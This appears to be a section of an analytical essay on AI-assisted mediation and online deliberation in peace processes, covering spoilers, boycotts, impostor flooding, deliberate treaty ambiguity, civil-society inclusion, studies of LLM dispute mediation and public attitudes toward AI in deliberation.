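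Stedman describes three ways to respond to spoilers, which are giving them what they want, teaching and rewarding better behaviour, and coercing them. Misjudging the type of spoiler can be disastrous, because concessions that satisfy a limited spoiler may help a total one prepare for the next attack. In Angola, about 300,000 people died after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the 1992 election result and returned to war.

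People who disrupt an online forum needn't use violence, so they fit better with the wider definition in the dissertation *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?*, which includes nonviolent strategies. The simplest such strategy is a boycott. In the invented country, four of 20 B speakers approve of the majority-framed statement about schools. If 14 of the 16 opponents stay away, four of the remaining six approve, and B's approval rate rises from 20 to 67 percent. The boycott makes the statement look more acceptable to B speakers than it is, and organisers who publish only percentages would hide this.

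Cambodia's peace process survived a boycott by the Khmer Rouge, partly because the UN went ahead with elections. Stedman calls this the "departing train" strategy, in which the process continues on schedule whether or not the spoiler takes part. It works only if those who stay out lose something. The Cambodian election decided who would govern, whereas an online consultation that decides nothing gives a boycotter little reason to return.

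Spoilers can also flood a forum with fake or coordinated participants. Sharoff lists the flooding of deliberation with text as a risk of language models, which can write thousands of answers that all sound different. Small groups are the easiest target. Seven of the ten C speakers approve of the parity statement. If 26 impostors register as C speakers, reject the parity statement and approve the majority-framed one, C's approval of parity drops to 19 percent. The majority-framed statement then wins under max-min agreement with 20 percent.

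Checking identity documents would stop many impostors, but it would also frighten away people who need anonymity. Acting against one danger can increase another, as happened in Rwanda. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to make the president carry out the peace agreement, and this encouraged extremists outside the agreement to attack it. A less risky approach for a forum is to let trusted organisations in each community hand out single-use invitations without recording who receives them, although those organisations could still invite only their friends.

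Participants can also exaggerate their positions to influence the text. In the earlier example of the Habermas Machine's first drafts, a minority at −1 got a text at 0.42. If the minority pretends to be at −2 and its weight stays the same, the text moves to 0.13. The majority can exaggerate too, and the text then reflects which side does so more effectively.

Stedman's types suggest caution about having a moderator filter out extreme answers. A demand for separate schools may sound extreme to A speakers, but a government could meet it, whereas a call to expel all A speakers can't be part of any compromise. A filter that removes both would silence people with limited demands along with those trying to wreck the process.

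### Vague words and closed doors

Human mediators sometimes write vague text on purpose. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel could read this as some of the territories and Arab governments could read it as all of them, though the French version fits the Arab reading better. In Northern Ireland, the parties to the Good Friday Agreement committed to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitaries to disarm, but the text didn't clearly make disarmament a condition for taking office.

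Unlike an anodyne statement, such wording has major consequences. Each leader can defend the text at home, and the parties postpone a question that would have stopped them from signing. In Northern Ireland, power-sharing began before the dispute over weapons was settled, and that dispute repeatedly disrupted it until the IRA finished disarming in 2005. Vagueness also increases the need for protection. Walter found that the agreements with the least developed political arrangements tended to have the strongest outside guarantees.

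A mediator who leaves a clause vague needs to know what each side can't say in public and who will later settle what the clause means. An AI mediator trained to write clear statements may remove a useful ambiguity. It may also introduce an ambiguity by accident, leading to a dispute nobody has planned for. Chatbots could make deliberate ambiguity harder for human mediators too, since any angry supporter can paste in a treaty and ask which side gave way.

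Secrecy helps for similar reasons. Konya and colleagues observe that unofficial talks can let people discuss difficult issues more openly and keep enemies in contact when official channels have closed. A party leader might tell a mediator in private that the party could manage without the police ministry, then deny having said so. Typing the same sentence into an AI system creates a record that someone could leak or demand in court. Organisers can run the model on their own computers and delete the logs, but the leader has to trust them to do so.

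When leaders negotiate in secret, their supporters never hear the reasons for a compromise. Online dialogues could help by consulting the public on the subjects under negotiation without revealing what the leaders have offered.

### What citizens can make leaders do

Leaders may oppose a peace that an informed public wants. A politician who wins votes by defending A speakers against B speakers has little to gain from a popular compromise, and a commander may lose income or face prosecution when a war ends. A statement with 90 percent support on both sides changes these incentives only if citizens can reward or punish leaders for how they respond to it.

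Including citizens can still matter. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) examined whether peace agreements since the end of the Cold War included civil society groups, such as religious, women's and human rights organisations. Writing for the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources, Nilsson reports that agreements with civil society groups among the signatories were more likely to last, even after accounting for economic development and the length and intensity of the war.

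The reason is less certain. Parties that are already serious about peace may be more willing to let such groups in. Wanis-St. John and Kew, in *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations*, also find a strong correlation between participation and lasting peace, but don't claim that one caused the other. They find it even where the groups had no seat at the talks but could influence democratic negotiators. An online dialogue might work similarly if the negotiators need its participants' votes.

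Organised groups can do more than state an opinion. In Sudan, according to *Pushing the doors open*, they won a place in negotiations after mass protests had helped to topple President Omar al-Bashir. Women's groups or trade unions that approve a statement together might be able to organise a strike to defend it, which a thousand anonymous participants approving it separately can't do. This is a good reason to invite organisations as well as individuals.

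### Language models in angry disputes

Experiments on AI in disputes have involved much milder conflicts. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports two studies of a simulated dispute about a basketball shirt. The buyer thinks the seller promised a Kobe Bryant shirt and sent a plain one, but the seller denies promising it. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue about a refund, the reviews and an apology.

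In the first study, a GPT-4 model read 1,782 finished conversations, one exchange at a time, and rated how badly each needed a mediator on a scale from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 for those that ended with one, and they were higher where the participants had reported more frustration. In a separate comparison, 106 people read messages written by the model and by untrained human mediators, without knowing which was which. Seventy-one preferred the model's message and 35 preferred the human's. These people were observers, so their preferences don't show whether either message would have calmed the buyer or seller.

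In the second study, novice human mediators joined 98 live disputes. They had little effect, with the parties reaching agreement 81 percent of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77 percent when the mediator stayed silent. The researchers then checked when a newer model would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent in the other half. This difference of about nine disputes was not statistically significant. Mediators whose reasons for stepping in matched the model's did significantly better.

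The model may recognise good moments to intervene, or some disputes may be easier for both humans and models. No AI mediated a live dispute in either study. The comparison with novices also provides little evidence about how the model compares with professional mediators, and settling a dispute between a buyer and a seller doesn't require either side to disarm, as a peace agreement might.

Mediation organisations have so far used AI mainly to gather people's views, as in CMI's consultation of young Yemenis and the UN's digital dialogues. In its 2026 guidance, CMI also treats digital tools mostly as a way to include more people in a peace process. Neither the UN nor any mediation institute appears to have published a trial in which an AI mediated directly between armed parties, or one that compared human mediators with and without AI help.

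### Who would agree to take part

Many people may not want AI to do even the listening. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. Each person read about six tasks in a deliberation, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.15 standard deviations lower, and the quality they expected of the deliberation was 0.22 standard deviations lower.

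These effects were small and concentrated among people who see AI as risky or of little benefit. People with favourable views of AI showed little or no reluctance. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, which are the tasks researchers consider most promising. They minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking.

The British participants' preference for the Habermas Machine's statements doesn't contradict this, because they had already agreed to take part and had seen what the machine could do, while the Germans were only imagining it. Experience with the machine may win people over, but only if they are willing to take part in the first place.

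In a divided society, one group may distrust AI more than the other, perhaps because the government has used it to watch them. Members of that group who took part would then be unusually trusting of AI, and their approval would be poor evidence of what the rest of the group thinks. The German survey wasn't designed to compare ethnic groups, so organisers would have to ask local people how much they trust AI before choosing a tool.

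### AI as an assistant to human mediators

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that nobody expects software to guarantee a ceasefire. A human mediator would handle the threats, secrets and guarantees, and AI would help with listening and drafting.

Listening is the more promising use. Leaders often tell mediators that their followers would never accept a concession. If 70 percent of those followers say in a consultation that they would accept it, the mediator can challenge the claim, and a nervous leader can cite the result to critics at home. But the followers most likely to take up arms are the most likely to boycott the consultation. A mediator who forgot this could push a leader into a deal that splits the movement.

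If Walter is right, the parties often manage to write an agreement themselves, so help with drafting matters less than it seems. A model might be more useful for checking the agreement. For each step of a disarmament plan, it could list what each side would lose if the other stopped there. The parties could use the list to see where they need a guarantee or a different order of steps. Military and legal experts would have to check the list, and no published trial seems to have tested the idea.

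Keeping a human in charge doesn't remove the other problems. A busy mediator may read the AI's summary instead of the answers, and if the summary underrepresents a minority, the mediator then brings that error into the negotiations with their own authority behind it. Hale and colleagues warn that people who get good results from AI at first may keep relying on it after it starts to fail. The German respondents also disliked AI in these supporting jobs, so describing it as an assistant may not reassure them.

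A useful trial could start with training exercises and move on to local disputes over land or schools. Some mediators would get the AI tool and others an extra human assistant, since an extra person might help just as much as the tool. Each side would say separately whether the mediator had understood its position, and researchers would check a year later whether the parties had kept any agreement they reached.
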